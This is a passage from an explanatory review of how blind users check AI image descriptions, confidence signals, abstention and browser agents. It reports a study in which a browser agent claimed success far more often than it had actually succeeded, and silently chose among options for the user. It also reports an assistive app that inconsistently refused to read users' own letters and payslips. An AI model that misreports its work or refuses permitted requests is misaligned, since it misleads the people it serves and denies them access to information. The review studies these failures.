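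Every participant checked the AI's work. They inspected cells, sorted and filtered the data, drew on what they already knew about it, and questioned the same AI again, sometimes in a new chat. Nine also gave the output to a different AI. All but one said they would ask a sighted person about visual tasks. Participants still missed about half of the visual errors.

Of the 18 errors the researchers observed, 15 were visual, such as missing charts, wrong data points and incorrect colours. Participants missed about half of the errors. This is only a rough estimate because there were so few cases, but it shows that people can be sceptical of AI and still miss many of its mistakes. Some participants became confident in wrong answers when several models or chats agreed. Some also trusted a tool more because its interface was accessible or it had a good reputation, though neither shows whether a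 particular chart is right.

A sighted person can glance down a column and spot a number that looks out of place. A screen reader presents one element at a time, as Monash University's *Advancing Accessibility and Productivity for Blind Users with AI* explains. Jiang et al. (2023) cite earlier research showing that moving through a spreadsheet this way is slow and strains short-term memory.

Suppose the AI names the country with the highest inflation in 2022. To check this by listening, a blind user has to hear 162 numbers and remember the highest so far. At two seconds per number, this takes more than five minutes. Sorting the column is much faster, but a user who can do that didn't need to ask the AI.

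If the AI reorganises the whole table, the user has 1,782 values to check, one for each country and year. Hearing them all takes about an hour at the same speed, and comparing each with the original takes about two. Reorganising the table with ordinary spreadsheet commands could be quicker. Charts are harder to check because they have no cells to read. The user may need another AI to describe the chart, and then has to decide whether to trust it.

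Technical instructions raise a similar problem. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes blind people following an AI's instructions one step at a time, listening to the result and sometimes undoing the step to be safe. It reports that tasks which take sighted people seconds could take these users minutes or longer. A wrong instruction might also change the settings of the screen reader, which the user needs to fix the mistake.

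Linking an answer to its source saves effort only if the user can read the source easily. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a document reader that shows which parts of a file each answer came from. By the paper's own account, these links don't prove the answers correct or make it practical for a blind reader to check them in the original file.

### Why plausible errors get through

Since people can't check everything, they have to choose. The users whom Adnin and Das interviewed considered the context, the stakes, whether they could verify the information and how believable it was. A simple cost-benefit rule shows how these considerations fit together. Checking is worthwhile when

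p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the harm the error would cause, and c is the time and effort checking takes. The user has to estimate all four. A strange answer raises p, and a serious subject such as medicine raises L.

Suppose an app reads a 200 mg label as 100 mg. The answer sounds plausible, so the user's estimate of p stays low. Touch and background knowledge take little effort to use but are unlikely to reveal the mistake, so d is low for both. A sighted person would probably catch it, but asking one takes more effort. The user will find the error if they always have medicine labels checked, but not if they check only when a dose sounds odd.

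Background knowledge is a particularly weak check on a description because users and models both rely on what is common. Errors that fit ordinary expectations are therefore easier for the model to make and harder for the user to notice.

A run of good answers lowers p further. This is reasonable if the answers were good, but to the user a missed error looks like a correct answer. Suppose an app is wrong 20% of the time. A user who noticed every error would have about an 11% chance of hearing ten apparently good answers in a row. If she notices half the errors, the chance rises to 35%. If she then checks less and notices only one error in ten, it rises to 82%. The app's record seems better to her even though its error rate hasn't changed.

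There is some evidence that people do stop checking as they come to trust an app. The diary participant, for example, gradually gave up cross-checking after a series of accurate answers. Hong and Kacorri also asked their 12 participants about the apps they already used. In nine of the 20 combinations of person and app, the person never verified the results. Trust was a common reason, and one participant said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". Others felt that they would recognise an error without a separate check. In six combinations, people said they had never encountered an error, though they may have missed some.

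These interviews took place at one point in time, so they can't show that trust caused the lack of checking. People may also check less because they have moved on to easier tasks or are tired of checking. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same users over months and test them at different stages with descriptions that contain known errors.

### Whether experience solves the problem

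Experienced users who know which tasks an app does well may have good reason to trust its answers on those tasks, even if they can't check each one. The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed used AI selectively and advised beginners to experiment where a mistake would do no harm. One avoided using AI to look for stains on clothes or find dropped objects, because errors were likely and hard to verify. Another tested apps with a sighted partner and learned that the apps read colourful packaging poorly.

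The detection figures cast doubt on the idea that practice is enough. Participants using URCam noticed 51% of the errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second round they also decided faster, averaging 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8. They felt less certain, partly because the app had given different names to the same product, but this doubt did not help them find more errors. However, URCam was new to them, and two rounds in one session gave them little time to learn its weaknesses, so longer practice might still help.

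To learn how reliable an app is, users need to find out when it was wrong. A sighted partner can tell them, but it takes many checks to establish a low error rate. An app that is wrong 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance of getting 30 answers in a row right. The checks also have to involve the same kind of task, because 30 correctly identified colours are little evidence that the app can read small print. An update to the app could also make the results out of date.

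Many experienced users feel confident about using AI to read text. Older text-recognition apps often made obvious mistakes, such as reading "dot com" as "dot corn", and users learned to correct them without thinking. However, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that users' trust in a newer multimodal model did not always match how correct its answers were. If a model reads "200 mg" as "100 mg", users can't recognize the mistake in the same way.

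## Ways to show a blind user how certain a description is

When an app can only guess the dose on a blurred label, it could warn the user by wording its answer cautiously, stating its confidence as a percentage, pointing out where repeated answers disagree, or declining to answer and explaining how to take a better photo. Such warnings help only if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones.

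### Calibration and how to measure it

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group a model's answers by stated confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. Then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. In this invented example, an app reads 100 labels.

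| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 | 6 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 20 | 2 |

The last column adds up to 14 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.14. The app is overconfident in every group.

A low ECE doesn't make a signal useful. If the app in this example reported its overall accuracy, 73%, as its confidence in every answer, its ECE would be 0, but the user couldn't use that number to decide which labels to check.

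Another measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. The app in the table scores about 0.70, while the app that always gives 73% scores 0.5. Developers could correct the first app's numbers, for example by replacing 95% with 85%, but such corrections would not help the second app because its number never changes.

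### Hedged wording

Older captioning systems calculated a confidence score for each caption, and software turned the score into a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure". Today's multimodal models usually write phrases like "it appears to be" as part of the answer, so they may not correspond to any score. A screen reader reads both kinds of phrase in the same voice as the rest of the description.

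Early evidence on how blind people respond to hedges comes from MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*. They first interviewed six blind Twitter users, who went through 14 tweets with images captioned by Microsoft software. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants about errors and explained what the confidence phrases meant.

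A tweet by Hillary Clinton mentioned people who think "our best days are behind us". Its photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption opened with a low-confidence warning and then described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. A participant in her fifties made sense of this by imagining that the skateboarder was an older man. She had rated her trust in the captions at only 50%, and she normally checked photos with her daughter before sharing them, yet she thought she would probably have retweeted this one. Another participant responded to a hedge with "okay, whatever".

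The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each participant heard ten tweets with captions in one of four styles.

| | Emphasis on being right | Emphasis on being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | An 80% chance of being right | A 20% chance of being wrong, followed by a best guess |
| Words | "I'm really confident" | A small chance of being wrong, followed by a best guess |

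Participants gave the captions an average of 3.9 out of 5 for overall trust, with no significant difference between the styles. But when a caption didn't fit its tweet, people trusted it less if the wording stressed the chance of error (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found it less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5). Numbers and words worked about equally well. MacLeod and colleagues recommended stressing the chance of error, since all four of the ill-fitting captions were at least partly wrong.

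The effect was small, and it applied to captions people already had reason to suspect. When a caption did fit its tweet, stressing the chance of error raised its helpfulness rating from 3.8 to 4.0. The researchers welcomed this, but at least two of the four captions that fit their tweets were also wrong. One described otters as a bear, and another mentioned broccoli in a dish of pasta with pesto. There is no sign that the wording helped anyone catch a plausible error.

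A hedge is also only as reliable as the confidence score it is based on. The software gave a 98% chance that one photo showed a horse on a lush green field, but the photo showed an alligator on a golf course. One group of participants heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this" before the incorrect caption.

### A stated percentage

The simplest way to get a percentage from a current model is to ask for one. The model writes the number as text, just as it writes the answer. Developers with access to the model's internal probabilities can instead calculate how likely it found each token, or piece of a word, in its own answer, and take the average:

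c = (1/T) × Σ p(token t | image, question, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the answer. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared the two methods on two small open models. The test used 100 photos of food, each with four possible labels. Software degraded the photos in six ways, including camera shake, glare and poor light, to imitate phone pictures.

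The stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, averaged 87% to 90% in each of the 19 conditions. In the darkest photos, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing, but its stated confidence still averaged 87%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on those photos was 0.65. The other model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a percentage.

On moderately bad photos, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated percentages did. Under strong glare, Qwen2-VL-2B got about 13 of 100 answers wrong, and the AUROC was 0.91 for token probabilities and 0.69 for stated percentages. The difference was even larger on clean photos, but that means little because the model made only one mistake there. Token probabilities failed too on the darkest photos, where accuracy dropped by 77 percentage points but the average token probability dropped by less than six. Ferdous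 therefore recommends checking the quality of the photo before the model answers. These were very small models, so larger ones may do better.

Training can improve a model's stated confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports cutting the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested the same method and found that, despite the lower ECE, the stated confidence was no more closely tied to the steps behind an answer. Its link to what the model had seen in the image was the weakest. Stated confidence can therefore be right on average over thousands of photos and still be a poor guide to whether the dose was readable in a particular user's photo.

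Models also predict their own weaknesses badly. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked open models how far their accuracy would fall as images got worse. Nearly all predicted that blur would lower it, but the average drop across the other models almost always predicted a model's actual drop better than its own estimate did. Commercial models predicted their drops better than the open models did, but no better than this average.

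An app could use such measurements directly by calculating how blurred a photo is and looking up how often the model has been wrong on similar photos. In a related approach, described in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict from the image and question alone whether a commercial model would get the answer wrong. For GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, these predictions had an AUROC of about 0.8. An app could use such a prediction to warn the user before the model has written anything, without relying on the model to assess itself.

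Even accurate percentages are awkward in a spoken description with many claims. If there are ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Reporting "60% confident" would make a mostly accurate description sound poor without telling the user which claims are doubtful. A separate percentage for each claim would give the user that information, but they would have to listen to ten numbers.

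### Disagreement among repeated answers

Models generate text partly at random, so an uncertain answer may change when an app runs the same question again. Using several models adds more variation. Comparing the answers automates a check that many blind users already do when they try a second app.

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested the idea with 15 experienced users of AI descriptions, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception. They chose nine difficult images. Three were hard for models to interpret, such as a map, three were poor photos, and three called for an opinion, such as whether an outfit works. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described every image three times, giving nine descriptions per image.

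For three of the images, a participant heard a single description. For another three, they got a list of all nine. For the rest, they got an aggregated display, for which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke the nine descriptions into separate facts and merged them. This display included a full description with the variations built in ("red, pink, or magenta") and a short summary of where the models' descriptions agreed, where they disagreed and which details came from only one model. Participants had four minutes per image to point out anything incorrect, speculative or subjective.

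| Claims that participants flagged | One description | List of nine | Aggregated display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| False positive | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comment | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The averages come from the totals, so they include the false positives. Participants produced more false positives when they had more to compare, but these didn't make up a larger share of the claims they flagged as incorrect or speculative. The share flagged by mistake was 22% with one description, 20% with the list and 13% with the aggregated display. Some of these mistakes arose because a model had left something out. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because other models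 hadn't mentioned the country.

The table shows how many claims people flagged, but not what share of the errors they caught. Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so people flagged more claims partly because there were more errors to find. The lower reliability ratings were appropriate for images chosen to be difficult, but the study didn't test whether people would also become too suspicious of descriptions of easy images.

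When participants had several descriptions, they relied heavily on disagreement between them, which was the cue for 97 of the 101 claims they flagged with the list and 112 of the 118 they flagged with the aggregated display. With only one description, they flagged 24 claims, including 13 because of missing detail, five because of cautious wording, and four because of past experience with AI.

Missing detail is a poor sign of error. If the strength on a medicine box is too blurred to read, one app might answer, "Ibuprofen tablets, strength unreadable," and another, "Ibuprofen, 200 mg, 24 coated tablets." The first answer is accurate, but a user who distrusts gaps and cautious words will trust the second. One participant in the study judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.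 If developers pick or train models by asking users which descriptions seem reliable, they will favour models that fill gaps with confident, invented details.

How an app presents disagreement between descriptions also affects how easily a listener can follow it. Nine descriptions of 80 words each take three minutes to hear at 240 words a minute, and the listener has to remember them all to notice a difference. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list of descriptions too much to process, and 11 preferred the short summary.

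Participants agreed less on how the app should convey the level of support for each claim. In one example, five of the nine descriptions called a coffee table's top marble, three called it glass and one called it wood. The app could name the models behind each version, give percentages, use phrases such as "moderately supported", or list the versions without comment. Five participants liked the model names best, because they could learn which model was good at what. Four chose percentages, and four chose the list without comment because it sounded more natural. Only two chose the phrases, which others called ambiguous.

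The percentages can mislead, however. All three votes for glass came from Claude, so "33%" meant that one model had given the same answer three times.

### When models agree on the same error

Suppose three models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. They give the same wrong answer at most that often, since they might make different mistakes.

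Now suppose that one photo in ten is badly blurred. Each model is wrong on 82% of the blurred photos and 2% of the others, so its overall error rate is still 10%. All three are now wrong on about 5.5% of photos, 55 times as often as before. If the blur also leads them to the same common dose, their wrong answers will match. Three matching answers would then be wrong about 6% of the time overall, compared with 10% for a single answer, and 99% of the time on blurred photos.

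Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, measured this kind of agreement. They generated 781 pictures, each containing a misspelled word in a setting that suggested the usual spelling, such as "ieopard" on a sign where a reader would expect "leopard". They then asked models to copy the word exactly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical answers for 474 pictures, and 18 of those answers were wrong. In 16 of the 18, all three models replaced the printed word with the expected one. If their errors were independent, their individual error rates would imply about three such cases.

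Adding a fourth model, Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, and requiring all four to agree removed 165 correct answers and none of the 18 errors. The pictures were designed to mislead models in the same direction, so everyday photos should produce fewer shared errors. But blur, which is common in blind people's photos, made all 15 models in the study substitute the expected word more often.

Hou and colleagues tested models with ordinary images and more than 17,000 questions. They counted a model as wrong only if it failed a question three times out of three. For each pair of models, 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one got wrong were ones that both got wrong. If each model had failed a fifth of the questions independently, this overlap would have been about 11%. When two models failed the same question, they made the same type of mistake, such as miscounting, in 71% to 76% of cases.

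Part of the reason may be that models miss the same things. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much each model's predictions changed. The images where the blur had little effect tended to be the same across six open models. In six of the examples, three models all gave a wrong answer with over 99% confidence.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

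p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With two error rates of 10%, this comes to 1% if ρ is 0 and 4.2% if ρ is 0.36. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study pairs of text models judging true and false claims. On one measure, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and on another measure it rose slightly. The problem may also persist as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

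Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker way to gauge certainty. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026), a small model kept misreading the same parts of screenshots, even with randomness in its answers. Parts it had misread before made up 36% of its new readings but 93% of its new errors.

Disagreement between models is a good reason to check an answer, but agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because a blurry photo can mislead all of them. Taking a new photo is often a better check than asking another model, since it can remove the blur.

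### Declining and asking for a better photo

An app that declines to describe a photo gives the user nothing false to act on, and its reply is short, which matters to someone listening. Developers can make the app decline when confidence is below a minimum, instruct the model to decline when the evidence is insufficient, or have the app check the photo before describing it.

Telling a model to abstain when it can't answer doesn't work well on its own. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gave three leading models questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. With ordinary instructions, the models made up answers to nearly all of them. An extreme instruction to abstain raised the abstention rate from 1% to 41%. Having several models check each other also raised the rate, but lowered accuracy. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models often kept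 the same answer even after blur had made the outlines of objects indistinguishable.

An app may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the photo. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app's refusals seemed to depend partly on how participants phrased their questions. Someone who gets an answer after rewording a question about a label may reasonably assume that the label was readable all along.

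Checking the photo's brightness and sharpness first avoids some of these problems. Simple software can do this in a fraction of a second, and it would catch the dark photos on which both confidence signals failed in Ferdous's test. It would not catch a bright, sharp photo of the wrong side of a box.

The app can sometimes fix the problem without the user's help. When Cheng and colleagues cropped their pictures to the printed word and enlarged it where necessary, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 67% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 85% to 94%. Cropping removed the misleading scenery but also changed the size of the text, so it isn't clear how much each change helped. An app could crop the original photo before asking the user for another, although this can't recover digits that blur has destroyed.

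If the user does need to take another photo, "image unclear" gives her nothing to do differently. A more useful message would name the fault and the movement that corrects it:

- If the right end of the label is missing, the app could ask her to move the phone a hand's width to the right.
- If the digits are too small, it could ask her to halve the distance. This doubles their height in the photo, from 5 pixels to 10 in the earlier example of a box on a counter.
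- If the room is dark, it could ask her to turn on a light, which a blind person may have no other reason to do.
- If it can find no dose at all, it could ask her to turn the box over.

These suggestions are based on how photos fail. Only trials with blind photographers can show which instructions are easy to carry out. Moving closer, for example, may push part of the label out of the frame. After two or three failed attempts, the app should suggest another method, such as scanning the barcode or asking a sighted person.

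An app can also decline to answer part of a question. If it says "These are ibuprofen tablets, but the strength is too blurred to read," the user gets the useful information and knows what is missing. Users tend to distrust gaps in an answer, so explaining why the app declined may matter as much as declining.

### When an app should answer

Whether an app should answer depends on what an error would cost. Let p be the probability that the answer is right. If the app answers, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of an error. If it declines, the user pays the cost of declining, such as the time it takes to retake the photo or find help. The app should therefore answer only if

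(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of declining

Rearranging this gives the minimum confidence:

p > 1 − (cost of declining / cost of an error)

The costs below are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| | Colour of a shirt | Dose of a tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | 2 | 1,000 |
| Cost of declining | 1 | 5 |
| Expected cost of answering when 90% sure | 0.2 | 100 |
| Minimum confidence for answering | 50% | 99.5% |

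At 90% confidence, the app should name the colour of a shirt but decline to read a medicine dose. Declining is worse for the user in the case of the dose, because they may have to wait for help, but a misread dose could do much more harm than the wait.

The rule depends on the real probability that an answer is right, so poor calibration can reverse the decision. If the app is 99.9% confident in a dose but such answers are right only 95% of the time, the expected loss from answering is 50 instead of 1, and the app will answer when it should decline. A low ECE doesn't rule this out, because it averages over all answers, and most of them may be about low-stakes things like shirts.

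High thresholds are also hard to verify. To be reasonably sure that an app reads more than 99.5% of doses correctly, developers would need about 600 correct answers in a row on similar photos. If they can't show this for blurred photos, the app should treat a blurred dose as unreadable, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

Users bear the consequences of a wrong or missing description, and they weigh those consequences differently. In the interviews by MacLeod and colleagues, one participant preferred more information even if it could be wrong, so that he could decide for himself whether to trust it. The woman who would have retweeted the skateboarder preferred less information that she could rely on. The same person may also want different settings at different times, since going without a description matters much less when a sighted friend is in the room.

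### Too many warnings

People may ignore an app that constantly warns them, or stop using one that often declines to answer. One of the Twitter users thought the confidence phrases were the least useful part of what he heard, since most people would understand that an algorithm had written the captions. He had a point, because a warning on every answer doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong. If an app gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and attaches a warning to all of them, an answer with a warning is still wrong 10% of the time.

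Now suppose the app attaches warnings to only 20 answers, including eight of the ten errors. An answer with a warning is wrong 40% of the time, and an answer without one is wrong 2.5% of the time. The user hears fewer warnings and has a much better reason to act on each. The objection is therefore much weaker against selective warnings than against general disclaimers, provided that the signal behind the warnings can separate right answers from wrong ones. Where it can't, caution may only make the app less useful, as with the fourth model in the test by Cheng and colleagues.

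Participants in the study by Chen and colleagues did not seem to mind the extra information. Fourteen of the 15 preferred hearing variations to a single description, and all 15 wanted to use the system in future. They could also try it on their own images, and 14 of the 18 they chose involved high stakes, such as health, navigation or the path of a tornado. But each session lasted only 90 minutes, so the study can't show whether people would still listen to the variations after a month.

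An app could stay brief by default, mention doubt only where it affects the user's question, and read out the variations on request. Users could set how much doubt they want to hear about. But people choose a setting based on how often they think the app is wrong, and they underestimate this when they miss its errors. For medicines, there is therefore a case for a strict default that users can change only deliberately.

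## What the system leaves out, refuses or decides for the user

A description can be accurate and still fail the user. An app may leave out a warning, summarise a letter that the user needed word for word, or refuse to describe a face. AI agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, can also make a choice without telling the user there was one. Better calibration doesn't solve these problems, because they can occur without the system saying anything false.

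### How a true description can mislead

Sighted people can look at a photo and see what its description leaves out. Blind people have to guess from what the app doesn't mention. Suppose one in five packets of biscuits carries a nut warning, and an app describes a packet without mentioning one. How much this should reassure the user depends on how reliably the app mentions such warnings. If p is the share of packets with a warning, m is the chance that the app mentions a warning when there is one, and the app never invents one, then

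P(warning | not mentioned) = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

If an app that mentions 95% of warnings doesn't mention one, the probability that the packet has a warning falls from 20% to about 1%. If the app mentions only 30% of warnings, the probability falls only to 15%. Both apps may describe the packet in the same words, and the user can't tell which kind she has.

Developers influence m through their instructions to the model. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues told their model to write a single sentence and leave out the obvious, so it had to guess what each user already knew. One participant, a Paralympic athlete, wrote that using the app felt "like pulling teeth to get all of the information".

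Summaries cause similar problems. The app sometimes read a label in full and sometimes summarised it, with no clear pattern. Its answers about cooking instructions occasionally left out the cooking time. A cook would soon notice that, but other omissions are harder to spot. "The council has turned down your parking permit" may be a true summary of a letter that also sets a 14-day deadline for appeals, but someone who doesn't know about the deadline has no reason to ask about it. An app could reduce this risk by stating whether it is reading or summarising, and how much text it has skipped.

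Tone can also mislead. The athlete wanted more information but less interpretation. She disliked phrases such as "warm setting", which she called "manipulative", and didn't think the app should "tell me how I should feel". Four other participants preferred neutral language by default. A blind person can't check "warm" against the picture, but a description such as "two people smiling under a yellow lamp" would let her judge the mood for herself.

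One of those four, a potter, regularly asked the app how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person, including whether they seemed "functional" or "realistic". So he wanted judgements about appearance, but only when he asked for them.

### Refusals in the diary study

The diary study's figures combine cases where the system declined to answer for lack of evidence with cases where it refused because of a rule, but the study's details suggest that many were refusals.

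The app declined to answer 59 questions that the researchers thought it could have answered from the photo. Of these, 28 were about text, most of which the app treated as sensitive, and 15 were about identifying people or objects. Yet it tended to guess at unreadable text. Users need it to answer when the text is readable and abstain when it isn't.

The refusals were also inconsistent. The app transcribed one man's letter about his salary payments in full but refused to read similar details from another man's post. A 19-year-old woman got several refusals when she asked about gender or eye colour, but two other participants had no trouble getting information about their own appearance. A rule protecting bystanders might explain that difference if she was asking about someone else, but not why another participant got past the restriction by accident with the misspelled request "Discord a man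 there".

Sensitive content is a normal part of using these apps. It appeared in 91 of the 551 diary entries, mostly as medical or financial details, names and addresses, or faces. If an app won't read a blind man's payslip, he may have to show it to a neighbour or colleague and lose the privacy the refusal was supposed to protect. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues similarly say that blind people may struggle to get this information privately in any other way.

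Sending such a photo to a company is a real privacy risk. An app could blur or mask private details before sending it, instead of refusing to read it. But the software may hide the wrong object, and a blind user can't see the mistake. Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Trying to Piece It Together*, interviewed 26 blind people about such tools and held focus groups with 16. They tested whether brief details about an object's colour, size or distance would help people detect these errors. Most participants found the details vague and designed around sight. They preferred that the app name the object and mention any text or logo on it.

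Participants also strongly rejected automatic prompts to hide private content, which they saw as potentially coercive. This seems to conflict with the diary study's recommendation that apps alert users to private details in a photo. But the study's example is fairly mild. The app mentions that it can see an address and explains how to move the camera to avoid it, "unless you want me to see the address as well". A blind person may not know that the address is in the photo, so the alert gives them information a sighted person would already have. The alert becomes coercive if the app keeps repeating it or won't continue until the user complies.

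### Whether apps should describe people

Participants mainly wanted a description of people in fewer than 1% of the diary entries, and the app declined most of those requests. They may have had little interest in such descriptions, or they may have learned not to ask. One man exploring a festive photo with the app asked what kind of event it showed, then whether there were two men in it. He also wanted to know whether they appeared to be in a relationship. A sighted person could count the men but would have to guess at their relationship.

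The argument for describing people is that blind users should have access to the same visual information as sighted people. Sighted guests at a family gathering can see who is smiling and what people are wearing, so an app that withholds this from a blind guest gives the people in the photo almost no extra privacy.

The main argument against letting an assistive app analyse the faces in a photo is that the people in it haven't agreed to this. The argument is strongest when the app would name strangers. Sighted people recognise their friends by sight but usually don't learn a stranger's name that way, so equal access justifies recognising friends for a blind user but not naming strangers.

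Limiting recognition to friends would also prevent many mistakes. Suppose software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. Comparing a stranger's face with those of a million people would produce about ten false matches, while comparing it with those of 50 friends would produce one only about once in 2,000 photos. The friends could also be asked for permission, which is impossible with a million strangers.

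Gender and emotion pose a different difficulty because the app would have to infer them from appearance. A wrong guess can lead a blind person to address someone incorrectly, with no visual cue to make them reconsider. Sighted people make this mistake too, but based on their own judgement. The 19-year-old participant wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats" instead of silence. However, people easily ignore caveats, as the experiments with captions on Twitter showed. A safer default would be to describe visible details, such as a beard, a floral dress or a frown, and guess only if the user asks.

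### Agents that choose without asking

When an AI agent shops or books travel, it can fail to offer the user a choice, as well as omit facts. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with four blind and low-vision people who had never used an agent. For a week, the participants typed requests into a browser agent based on TaxyAI, an open-source program that ran on GPT-4 by default. They made 576 requests that the websites could fulfil, and the agent reported completing 484 of them. The researchers then checked what it had done.

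| What the agent did before reporting success | Requests |
|---|---|
| Completed the task correctly | 189 |
| Failed to carry out the task | 113 |
| Left gaps in the request unfilled or used default settings | 107 |
| Picked one of several options that fitted the request | 75 |

Only 39% of the reported successes were real. In one of the other cases, a participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavours shared the lowest price, and some had better ratings than others. The agent put one in the basket without mentioning the rest. It had followed the request, so nothing about the result seemed wrong. In follow-up interviews, participants had been unaware of the other options in 95% of such situations. With only four participants, the exact percentage means little, but the omissions clearly tended to go unnoticed.

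The researchers then built Morae, an agent that pauses when the user has a real choice to make. Before each step, a multimodal model generates questions about the request, such as whether several products fit it or whether a travel date is missing. It answers them using the page and the record of earlier steps. Morae then does one of four things:

- If it hasn't yet taken a step needed to reveal the options, such as sorting products by price, it does that first.
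- If there is a choice and it has enough information to describe the options, it pauses and presents them in a form that works with a screen reader.
- If there is a choice but it lacks important details, such as the flavours, it collects them.
- If there is no choice, it continues.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. They ran each task three times and counted a pause as correct only if it came at exactly the right step. Morae succeeded in 65.6% of the tasks that required a pause, compared with 50.8% for Operator, OpenAI's web agent. When the researchers instructed a model to pause whenever a preference was unclear and gave it three examples, it succeeded in only 18%.

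Morae succeeded in 44.8% of the tasks that didn't require a pause, compared with 55.5% for Operator. It often paused when it didn't need to, and only about 60% of its pauses were correct. On these figures, Morae would succeed in more tasks than Operator overall only if at least 42% of tasks involved a choice. In the field study, the researchers found a choice in 32% of the feasible requests, but they looked for choices only where the agent had wrongly reported success, so the true share may be higher.

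Success rates count every failure equally. An unnecessary pause wastes some of the user's time, but she knows it happened. If the agent doesn't pause when she has a real choice to make, she may end up with the wrong product or flight and never learn there was an alternative.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI in two-hour sessions, with nine tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor.

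| Average result | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Completion time, in seconds | 129 | 87 | 56 |
| Awareness of the results, out of 7 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Variety of choices (entropy) | 1.58 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

Entropy measures how varied the final choices were, and is 0 if everyone ends up with the same option. TaxyAI's score of 0.22 means people got nearly the same result whatever their tastes. Choices varied much more with Morae, as expected if people were choosing for themselves.

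All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it was the slowest. Part of its advantage probably came from better feedback. Morae played a sound for each action, while Operator showed its progress in streamed screenshots, which a screen reader can't read. The study was small. Its tasks came from the same set as the technical test, so many involved the kind of choice Morae was designed to find.

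Today's agents are much more capable than these, but they still have to ask which flavour someone likes or use an earlier answer. They also have to decide which choices are worth an interruption. One participant was happy to let the agent continue alone but thought other blind users might want more pauses. Peng and colleagues suggest scoring each step for uncertainty and pausing sooner for a payment than for scrolling. This follows the same logic as the rule for abstention, since a wrong payment does more harm than a short delay.

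### What developers' rules require

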